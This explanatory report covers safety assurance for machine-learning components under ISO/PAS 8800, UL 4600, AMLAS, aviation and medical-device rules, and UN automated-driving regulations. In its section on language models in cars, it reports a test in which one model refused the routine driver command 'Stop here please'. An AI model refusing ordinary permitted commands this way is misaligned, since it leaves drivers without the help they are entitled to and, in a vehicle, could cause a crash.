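*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* argues that the safety case for a learned component must include statistical arguments about its remaining failure rate. ISO/PAS 8800 combines numerical targets with qualitative arguments. Developers who measure a score of 0.90 must also give reasons, as well as numbers, to show that the test images resemble British roads, that the labels are right and that a better score means less danger.

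An "informative" annex to the August 2024 draft gives an example of such an argument for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It uses *assurance claim points*, places in the argument where developers attach a justification for trusting a step. The draft gives one example each for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) goes further and calculates confidence at such points with a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. The calculation makes the assumptions visible, but its result is no more reliable than the probabilities people put in.

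Precise numerical requirements can still depend heavily on judgement, as the hands-off driving example shows. Abbaspour and colleagues require the network to classify correctly whether the car is on a permitted road at least 99% of the time, and to make no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also require a confidence score at least five times a second. If the network classifies the road at the same rate, it produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, and the 99% requirement allows 1,800 of them to be wrong. The two limits agree only if 1,800 wrong outputs in a row, lasting six minutes, count as a single false classification.

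They then compare the test results with a target for the vehicle, for example at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the vehicle meets the target only if at most one in 1,000 false classifications leads to an undesired event. If the measured risk is too high, the developers tighten the requirements, for example by raising from 0.80 to 0.85 the confidence below which the car asks the driver to take over. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept. It shows that someone has to justify the factor of 1,000, a step that Werling and colleagues found missing from the standards.

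### A worked example: estimating a battery's charge

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied the approach to a simpler system, a network that estimates an electric car's battery charge as a percentage from voltage, current and temperature readings.

If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery can then overheat and, at worst, release gas into the passenger compartment.

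**Requirement on the model.** The team places the network in a *safety cage*, where a simple conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate when the battery is in danger. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262, which leaves fewer safety requirements for the network. The network must still handle sensor readings that are stuck, shifted or out of range. The study sets no limit on the estimate's error. A real project would need one, such as "no more than 5 percentage points too low".

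The training data must be relevant, representative and as complete and free of errors as possible, and developers must check that the data remain valid while the system is in service. The network the team tested falls well short because it was trained on only six discharge cycles and no charging, which is when a battery gets overcharged. Skoglund and colleagues think the results are still illustrative for charging. Even if a network made no dangerous errors in six independent test cycles, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of such errors would be 39% per cycle. To support a limit of one in 1,000, developers would need about 3,000 cycles without a dangerous error.

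A computer stores each reading as 64 bits. The team fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the network's estimates with those from undisturbed data. They tested both values for 62 of the bits in each of the three inputs (voltage, current and temperature), a total of 372 faults. Voltage faults caused the largest errors and temperature faults the smallest. With a bit stuck at 1, the greatest effects appeared below about 44% charge for voltage, above 72.6% for current and below 32.9% for temperature.

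The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1. If the eleventh bit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.8 does not change, because that bit is already 1, but a reading of 0.4 becomes 1.6. The voltage fault therefore has no effect until the scaled voltage falls below 0.5, so a test with a nearly full battery would miss it. A simple range check would catch the reading of 1.6. If the same bit sticks at 0, however, 0.8 becomes 0.2, which looks like a normal reading, so the monitor would also have to compare readings from different sensors.

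The team measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the results do not show which faults make the estimate too low. They compared the estimates with the network's own undisturbed output instead of the true charge, so the results show sensitivity to faults, not accuracy. They have not yet evaluated the monitor. If it reads the same voltage sensor as the network, a fault in that sensor could make both wrong. The case study is a useful demonstration of the method, but it does not establish that this estimator is safe.

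### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Many of these safeguards depend on a model's confidence. A confidence score is *calibrated* if, among all outputs with a score of 0.80, about 80% are correct. Without calibration, the threshold in a rule such as "hand over below 0.80" doesn't correspond to a known accuracy. Developers also want to detect *out-of-distribution* inputs, which differ substantially from the training data, such as snow for a network trained only on summer data.

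The August 2024 draft covers calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs in an informative annex of optional measures. These measures are sound but offer limited protection. A network can be calibrated on average and still be overconfident in fog, and a detector for unfamiliar inputs may fail to flag a wheelchair user at dusk because the image looks ordinary enough.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. If a detector checks ten frames a second and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. Developers can make the car wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts, but it then reacts later to real problems. They therefore have to measure the detector's errors in the same way as the network's before counting it as protection.

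### Alignment in a few short passages

Carmakers have begun to put large language models into vehicles, and some researchers have connected the models to the controls. A model can then understand the words of an instruction and still fail to do what people want. ISO/PAS 8800 defines *value alignment* as AI behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". The definition does not resolve conflicts between values and intent, such as when a driver tells the car to break the speed limit. In the 2024 draft, the passage on "alignment of intention" is at most about a page long.

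Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, examined the five measures that the document suggests:

- *Adversarial testing* looks for inputs that make the model misbehave. It can find failures but cannot show that none remain.
- *Ethical frameworks* help people decide which behaviour is acceptable. They do not measure what the model does.
- *Value specification* usually means written instructions to a finished language model. Nobody can rely on these in a safety-critical setting without testing them there.
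- *Reward modelling* trains the model on judgements of its answers. It is expensive, and generally only the model's original developer can do it.
- *Robustness testing* checks whether performance holds up when inputs vary. It needs a well-defined task.

The researchers, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, then tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that turns a driver's spoken words into vehicle commands. They gave 30 commands to each of four language models. When the driver said "Stop here please", three models chose to stop, but GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to help, which would be harmless in a chat window but could cause a crash in a car.

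Speed was a more consistent problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to command, GPT-5.2 took 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 took 3.7. At 100 km/h, a car travels 86 metres in 3.1 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before it answers, once took 105 seconds.

The experiment is too small to estimate how often such failures happen, and Feakins and colleagues do not use it that way. The only refusal they report came from the oldest model. Even with no refusals in thirty commands, the 95% upper limit on the refusal rate would be about 10%. The models matched the system's simple keyword rules in only 57% to 70% of cases, but those rules map "Please speed up" to a lane change to the left, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error.

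Their broader criticism does not depend on these numbers. The data requirements in ISO/PAS 8800 assume that somebody can inspect the training data and fill the gaps. A carmaker that buys access to a closed language model can do neither. It can choose between models, test them in the car and add a monitor, but Feakins and colleagues found it unclear how such a monitor would work. Engineers can set safe limits for voltage and temperature in the battery example, but they have no equally simple limits for what a driver might say and what the car should do in response.

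## What must a safety case contain under UL 4600?

While ISO/PAS 8800 requires an argument about the AI inside a vehicle, UL 4600 requires developers to argue for the safety of the whole vehicle and everything it depends on, including maintenance and any cloud software that plans its routes. The standard grew out of a talk that Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research gave at UL in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* gives this history and names Koopman as the lead technical contributor. The first edition appeared on 1 April 2020.

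### Claims, arguments and evidence

Slides by Edge Case Research (2020) explain the parts of a safety case as answers to three questions. Claims answer "What does safe mean?", arguments answer "Why do we think it's safe?" and evidence answers "Where's the data?" Here is a small invented example for a car with camera-based emergency braking:

- Claim: on city streets, at up to 50 km/h, the car stops for at least 99.9% of pedestrians standing in its lane.
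- Argument: the car needs at most 28 m to stop, so it stops in time whenever the camera detects the person from 40 m away.
- Evidence: the camera detected the person from 40 m in all of 3,000 independent test encounters. In brake tests on wet roads, the longest stopping distance was 28 m.
- Assumption: the people and the light in the tests resemble those on the streets where the car will drive.
- Counter-evidence: in a separate test at dusk, the camera missed 6 of 200 people in wheelchairs.

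By the 3/n rule, 3,000 encounters without a miss support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000. The wheelchair test does not contradict that result, but it undermines the assumption that the result holds on the street. If wheelchair users at dusk make up one in 1,000 encounters, their 3% miss rate adds only 0.003 percentage points to the overall rate, so the claim may still be true. But the miss rate for those users is 30 times the claimed limit. The developers could retrain the network, keep the car off the road at dusk, or make a separate claim for each group of pedestrians.

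The developers also decide what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 defines it as acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, after mitigation, "as defined by the safety case". The standard highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, so that many small risks don't exceed the acceptable total unnoticed.

### How the case is assessed

Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that "we're standardizing the safety case" rather than the product. Each clause sets a requirement and lists *prompt elements*, which are topics developers must consider. These range from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. Developers may set aside prompts that do not apply to their vehicle. In a letter to the US standards institute NIST, UL (2021) described four grades of criteria: mandatory, required, highly recommended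 and recommended.

These lists give a new company some of the knowledge that others gained from experience, so it is less likely to miss hazards that others already know about. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

Developers must also keep a hazard log, a running list of known hazards and what they have done about each. The scope of the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), includes this requirement. Some clauses set minimum evidence requirements. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the voting draft requires at least the rates of missed objects and false detections to support a claim that perception works acceptably. UL (2019) made that draft public, and most of its text is identical to the first edition.

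Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes a self-assessment, in which experts from the development team examine the technical content, followed by an independent assessment, which mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The independent assessor may work for the same company, although Koopman encourages developers to use an outside firm. The resulting report states how far the case conforms to the standard but does not reveal the case's contents, which the developer does not have to publish. The people who built the vehicle may therefore be the only ones who examine the case's technical arguments in depth.

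### What UL 4600 leaves to the developer

UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk, no pass/fail test and no design process. UL's *Intent and key principles* also places ethical decisions about releasing a product outside the standard's scope. Developers may choose any sensors and software, and they may use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 within the case or follow other standards. This flexibility made sense in 2020, when the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it. But two companies can both conform while accepting very different risks, so someone must still decide whether the risk is low enough.

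Companies can use other documents to fill some of the gaps in UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines the standard with ISO 5083, a newer document on automated driving that adds risk criteria and validation metrics.

UL 4600 requires the safety case to address conditions that developers exclude from the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) but that may still occur. UL gives the example of a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow. Snow may still fall without warning during a trip, so the developers must argue that the vehicle can end the trip safely by stopping in its lane. They must also show with evidence that unexpected snow is rare enough in that location for the added risk of these stops to be acceptable.

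Suppose unexpected snow forces a fleet to make 200 such stops a year, and one in 1,000 leads to an injury. The developers must then count one injury every five years in the vehicle's total risk. In a city with ten times as many such stops, there would be two injuries a year, and the same argument might fail. Similarly, developers who exclude unpaved roads might rely on maps to keep the vehicle off them, but they must also consider a paved road that has temporarily lost its markings during resurfacing.

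### Machine learning, simulation and human supervision

For a learned component, developers must consider how inaccurate, incomplete or biased data could affect safety, including training data, test data and reports from vehicles in use. They must also consider how inaccurate simulation models could affect safety. UL points to section 8.5.6 as the part that specifically addresses AI. The safety case also covers the vehicle after release, when developers use safety performance indicators to check whether the case's claims still hold.

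Human supervision is largely out of scope because UL 4600 assumes that the vehicle drives without it. How well a person can supervise depends on attention, training and reaction time, which require different evidence. UL gives the example of a vehicle designed to warn a qualified driver ten seconds before handing over control. The standard covers a failure to give the full ten seconds' warning, but not whether ten seconds is long enough for the driver to take over. A company whose vehicles rely on remote drivers therefore needs another way to show that those drivers can keep the vehicles safe.

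### AMLAS: an argument for the learned component

UL 4600 contains criteria for assessing a safety case but no template for writing one. The University of York's AMLAS method provides a template for the learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Developers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
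2. They translate these into requirements that they can test on a model.
3. They specify the data and produce separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. They train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. They verify it, using data that had no influence on training.
6. They install it in the system and test the two together.

At the end of each stage, developers fill in an argument pattern, a reusable outline of how their evidence supports a claim. The translation in stage 2 can change a requirement considerably. In one example, a car 50 m from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct position. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the box it draws around a person be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits.

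The whole argument depends on an explicit assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, which developers have to justify in the safety case for the whole system. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning that ends before the model goes into use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), by Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, adds that producing the evidence takes a lot of manual work and that AMLAS does not fully address systems that adapt while running.

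### SMIRK: a published case with its numbers

Companies rarely publish a full safety case, but a Swedish research project published one for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows AMLAS and provides all 34 documents and other items of evidence that it prescribes. The paper predates ISO/PAS 8800 but remains useful because outsiders can check the reasoning against the results.

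SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision. A neural network then checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector rejects images that look too different from the training data. The car brakes if the network finds a pedestrian, the anomaly detector accepts the image, and a final plausibility check passes. The safety case's main claim is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within a narrow ODD: a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

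The team generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. Engineers who had not developed the model ran the verification tests, using human figures that were not in the training data.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
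| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The last row contradicts Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the complete component met all its requirements. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. SMIRK fails the written requirement with the anomaly detector and makes too many false detections without it. One of the two limits may be a mistake, and whether the conclusion holds depends on which one is right.

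Within 80 m, the anomaly detector reduced false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Over all distances, about 92% of the added misses were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The training data contained no construction workers, so the detector probably rejected the figure as unfamiliar. The average miss rate stayed within its limit and hid this problem, as an average could in the wheelchair example.

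The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations to cover every pair of values. SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the car barely slowed from 16 m/s before hitting someone who had started 20 m away. A car braking at full power should lose much more speed over that distance, so an assessor would want to know why it didn't. Neither collision violated the main safety requirement, which was to start braking when a collision was imminent. SMIRK did not brake for any of the simple shapes.

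Borg and colleagues acknowledge several gaps. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and all the simple shapes shared another, so more realistic signatures might have changed the results. The simulated roads contained only what the team had put there, which limited what the network could learn about objects other than people. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off within 10 m.

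SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians. The wheelchair user at dusk would be outside its design because of both posture and light. UL 4600 would still require a developer to argue that the risk from such encounters was acceptable.

### Do safety cases confirm what developers already believe?

Someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then looks for support. Critics say this encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, who introduced STPA, has argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

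The best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, a patrol aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that escaping fuel had most probably ignited on a hot pipe. A recent safety case for the aircraft should have revealed this danger, but the people responsible widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

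The Haddon-Cave review proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, rather than abandoning them. A checklist might not have helped either, since people who are sure of the answer can tick boxes as carelessly as they write arguments. But Nimrod shows that a safety case can give people false confidence while a serious hazard remains.

Independent review does not guarantee a sound safety case. QinetiQ, the independent adviser on Nimrod's safety case, failed to check the work properly. UL 4600's assessor could fail in the same way, especially if the assessor is an employee who mainly checks that the case is complete. Such an assessor would notice a missing hazard log but might miss a weak reason for closing a hazard.

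Another remedy is to record *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence may be wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes among them the possibility that personal bias has affected the case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made defeaters central to a stricter method, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Developers search for defeaters and construct *counter-cases*, which are arguments against the original claim. They record each defeater and their response to it, so a reviewer can see which doubts they considered.

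*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to general-purpose AI, explains that developers must respond to each defeater by defeating it, mitigating it, or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. In the wheelchair example, they could defeat it by showing that the test was faulty, or mitigate it by retraining the network. If they can neither remove nor reduce a significant doubt, the case has failed.

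Assurance 2.0 also uses *confirmation measures* to test how strongly evidence supports a claim. One such measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

Here E is the evidence and C is the claim. Suppose the camera misses either 0.1% of pedestrians, as its developers claim, or 1%. The chance of 20 encounters without a miss is 98% in the first case and 82% in the second. The ratio is only 1.2, so a clean result is weak evidence for the claim. For 500 encounters, the chances are 61% and 0.7%, a ratio of about 92. Calculating this ratio guards against a common form of confirmation bias, in which people count a success as support for a claim even though it would probably have happened if the claim were false. No single threshold for a sufficient ratio applies to every system, so developers must justify one for each.

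These methods still depend on the people who use them, because a team can record only the doubts it thinks of and can fill the record with ones that are easy to answer. Chen and colleagues list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Developers would therefore benefit from having people outside the team propose defeaters and decide whether the answers are good enough.

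A company can conform to UL 4600 while keeping its requirements and results private. SMIRK's were both public, so anyone could notice that the team had tested against 3% instead of 1% and challenge the test.

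## How do other industries contain or certify learned components?

Under the car standards, developers mostly have to show that a learned component is good enough. Makers of factory machines, aircraft and medical devices must show this too, but they also have methods for limiting the harm if the component falls short.

### Industrial machinery: leaving safety to a conventional function

A driverless warehouse cart might navigate with a neural network but also have a laser scanner and simple software that stops the cart when anything comes too close. The stop is a *safety function*, which keeps a machine in a safe state with respect to a specific hazard. If the cart travels at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s², it needs 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05 m to stop, so the scanner must detect obstacles from further away than that. Engineers can check that it does without knowing what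 mistakes the network might make.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, first sorts AI by its relation to a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged. The examples in the table apply TR 5469's levels to the cart.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
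|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make automatic decisions | A network recognises people and stops the cart |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the code that decides when to brake |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | An AI tool suggests tests for the brakes |
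| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network chooses the cart's route |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer predicts orders |

The second scale describes how far existing functional safety standards can apply. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely under those standards. Class II technology requires additional methods, and developers can identify ones that reduce the risk enough. For Class III, nobody knew of such methods when ISO/IEC published the report in January 2024.

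Parts of the same component can belong to different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. A learned model can be Class I if it is simple enough for engineers to analyse and verify after training.

At level D, existing methods are enough for all three classes, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level where a model may keep learning while in use. At every other level, Class III technology has no known route to acceptance, so developers have a strong reason to keep AI out of the safety function.

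A component outside the safety function can still cause harm. Suppose the scanner misses one obstacle in 100,000. If the network routes the cart through quiet aisles and the scanner has to stop it five times a day, the scanner will miss an obstacle about once every 55 years. If the network routes the cart through busy aisles and the scanner has to stop it 100 times a day, the interval falls to less than three years. This is why the route-finding network belongs at level C.

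The scheme also relies on judgement. ISO/IEC offers it only as an example. The border between Classes II and III depends on whether the extra methods reduce the risk enough, and the scheme sets no numerical threshold for that.

A conventional function can confine the AI's outputs to a safe range instead of stopping the machine, as the safety cage around the battery estimator does. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, limits that are too simple can make the AI behave just like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. For example, if the cart may never exceed walking pace, a network that can detect an empty aisle cannot make the cart go faster there. A conventional scanner can also miss obstacles. If it sweeps a single plane at ankle height, it will not detect a pallet sticking out from a shelf.

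TR 5469 contains no requirements, and some functional safety standards forbid AI, so ISO/IEC is writing a technical specification, TS 22440. BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems — Requirements* gives the proposed scope, which includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. The specification has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The examples part was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

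### Aviation: evidence about the learning

Aircraft developers, like carmakers, cannot trace a trained model directly to requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the joint AI committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gives this as a reason for writing a new standard.

The proposed substitute is *learning assurance*, which means evidence about the data, the training and the finished model's performance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduced the term in early guidance. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) quotes a passage in which the agency says the main challenge is guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on operational data outside its training set. Developers must therefore justify their data sets much as they do under ISO/PAS 8800.

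Engineers must check the model again after installing it, since they may have compressed it to fit the aircraft's computer. EASA's latest draft turns the usual V-shaped development process into a W, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters. The first V covers the data and the learning, and the second covers the implementation.

Developers also have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, with an *operational domain* for the whole system and a more detailed *operational design domain* for its AI part. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list altitude, lighting, weather and a permitted flying area as possible parameters. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that EASA treats these descriptions as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can tell whether the model was working under the declared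 conditions, even though they cannot tell which rule produced an output.

That is a weaker assurance. One use case in EASA's March 2024 concept paper is a visual landing guidance system. Suppose such a system finds the runway in camera images, and its developers declare that it works in daylight, with at least 5 km of visibility, on paved runways. The aircraft can check all these conditions during the approach. But if the developers overlooked worn runway markings, the system may be inside its declared domain and still receive images unlike its training data. Developers also get little help in setting the domain's boundaries because, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out, EASA does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives.

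The joint aviation standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, limits how much can depend on a learned component. Aircraft developers assign each function a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The August 2025 draft applies only to level C or less critical levels, and only to supervised learning that ends before the model enters service.

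A ceiling makes sense because testing alone cannot practically support the strictest failure targets. For large aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a "major" failure, which corresponds to level C, less than once in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, supporting the catastrophic target by testing alone would take 3 billion failure-free hours. Supporting the major target would take 300,000, which is within reach of a large test programme.

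The ceiling may change. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA has proposed lowering the required assurance level by one step for AI that is shown to make flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good argument for counting the accidents a system prevents, but the reduction would mean less scrutiny of a component because of its average benefit, which is weak evidence about its rare errors.

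None of these aviation documents is final. EASA published its first proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025 and a new draft of its non-binding concept paper on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), with comments on the draft open until 12 August. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA was still working on that proposal in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The target date for the joint standard has slipped from June to 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft in late October.

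### Monitors that hand over to a simpler controller

Aviation engineers expect learning assurance to fall short sometimes. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* quotes Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, describing a separate part of the framework, on reducing the remaining risk, as "an anticipation of the difficulty in some cases" of meeting the other provisions.

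A run-time monitor can reduce that risk. A learned controller flies the aircraft while the monitor checks for danger, and a simpler controller takes over if necessary. The simpler one may be slow or inefficient, but engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

Suppose a learned controller flies a delivery drone that must not cross the edge of its permitted area, and the backup controller can only brake and hover. The monitor must hand over while the backup still has room to stop:

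d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance from the edge at which the monitor must act, v is the speed towards the edge, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 3 m/s², d is 42 m. If a tailwind halves the deceleration, d rises to about 80 m. Engineers have to plan for the worst wind in which the drone may fly, so on calm days the monitor will interrupt some safe flights.

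This monitor stops the drone whatever caused the error, whether the network misread the drone's position or encountered a situation missing from its training data. Monitors that check inputs protect less against unforeseen problems. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that simple input limits are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, and SMIRK's anomaly detector showed that a more sophisticated check can reject ordinary people.

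The monitor and backup also need their own source of information. If both controllers use the same satellite position and it is off by 100 m, the monitor will calculate the distance from the wrong position, even if its calculation is correct. Engineers may use a learned component as the monitor, but they must then justify that it is independent enough of the component it monitors.

A pilot can also be the fallback, but EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The pilot needs training, a timely alert and a workable way to take control. When releasing the June draft, EASA (2026) said it also covers operations in which the human is remote or absent. If the human is absent, EASA suggests using an independent oversight system to do the job of a watchful human, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. Such a system would be much harder to verify than a rule about distance.

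### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

Retraining a model weakens the evidence gathered on earlier versions, a problem that also affects robotaxi fleets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before they go on sale, addresses this by letting manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new submission for each.

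As a hypothetical example, software might check brain scans for bleeding and move suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals and require each new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a test set that the developers have not used for training, with separate limits for each type of scanner. The impact assessment would include the risk that better results on new scanners come with worse results on old ones. If a version failed the test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. A version that looked for tumours, or that reported results without a radiologist, would be outside the plan and need a new review.

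If the plan allowed each version to be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, eight updates could reduce the detection rate from 95% to 87% without violating it. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed prevents this. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing, and the manufacturer tests 20 such models independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A reviewer should therefore ask for the number of failed attempts as well as the successful result.

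A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw. If the software misses bleeds near a new kind of implant, and the fix is to use a different type of scan, the manufacturer may have to wait for a new review before releasing the fix.

### When there is no simpler fallback

These methods protect people from an unforeseen error in very different ways. If the warehouse scanner detects an obstacle, it stops the cart whatever the network does. An aircraft monitor can give the same protection against any danger that engineers can express as a limit. The assurance ceiling keeps learned components out of functions where a single error could be catastrophic. A change control plan makes an update less likely to introduce an error, but it does nothing once an error occurs. In the brain-scan example, the radiologist protects the patient by still reading any scan that the software overlooks.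 That scan waits its normal turn, so the harm is a delay, which can still be serious.

Some systems have no equivalent of the scanner or the radiologist, partly because stopping may be dangerous. The cart can stop almost anywhere, but an aeroplane must keep flying, so its backup has to be able to land it. On roads, a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

Another reason is that checking an answer may be as hard as producing it. Simple arithmetic can show that a drone is about to leave its permitted area, but no formula can show that a network has missed a bleed or a pedestrian, because the checker would have to find what the network missed. Developers can add a second network as a check, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests using a different team, training data and labelling rules to make it differ from the first. This may catch many errors, but the second network is no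 simpler than the first, and both may fail on the same unusual case.

A fallback also needs time to act. A radiologist who reads a scan an hour later can still correct the software, but nobody can take back a drug dose once a pump has delivered it. A conventional limit on the dose would prevent the largest errors, but a dose within the limit could still be wrong for a particular patient.

If a product has no fallback, its safety depends on the learned component itself. Under the scheme in TR 5469, developers have to show that the component belongs in Class II at worst, with enough additional evidence to cover what existing standards cannot. If they can't, they have to leave it out of the safety function.

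## How do vehicle regulators check a manufacturer's safety argument?

A company that follows UL 4600 can choose its own assessor and keep its safety case private. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two sets of rules that instead require manufacturers to submit their safety case to a public authority or a designated assessor. The rules cover any automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while active. This includes driverless vehicles and Level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a driver.

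### One set of requirements under two treaties

Governments agree on technical rules for vehicles at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. The forum works under two treaties with different members, so it adopted two closely matching sets of technical requirements, one under each treaty. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their legal effects differ.

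UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. It binds the countries that adopt it, and each of them recognises the others' approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which also includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that places no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including the US and China, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026), part of GlobalAutoRegs' online collection of UN vehicle documents.

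Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the vote.

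The two treaties suit different ways of controlling vehicle sales. Under *type approval*, which the EU uses, an authority must test and approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. Under *self-certification*, which the US uses, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator acts later if it finds a problem.

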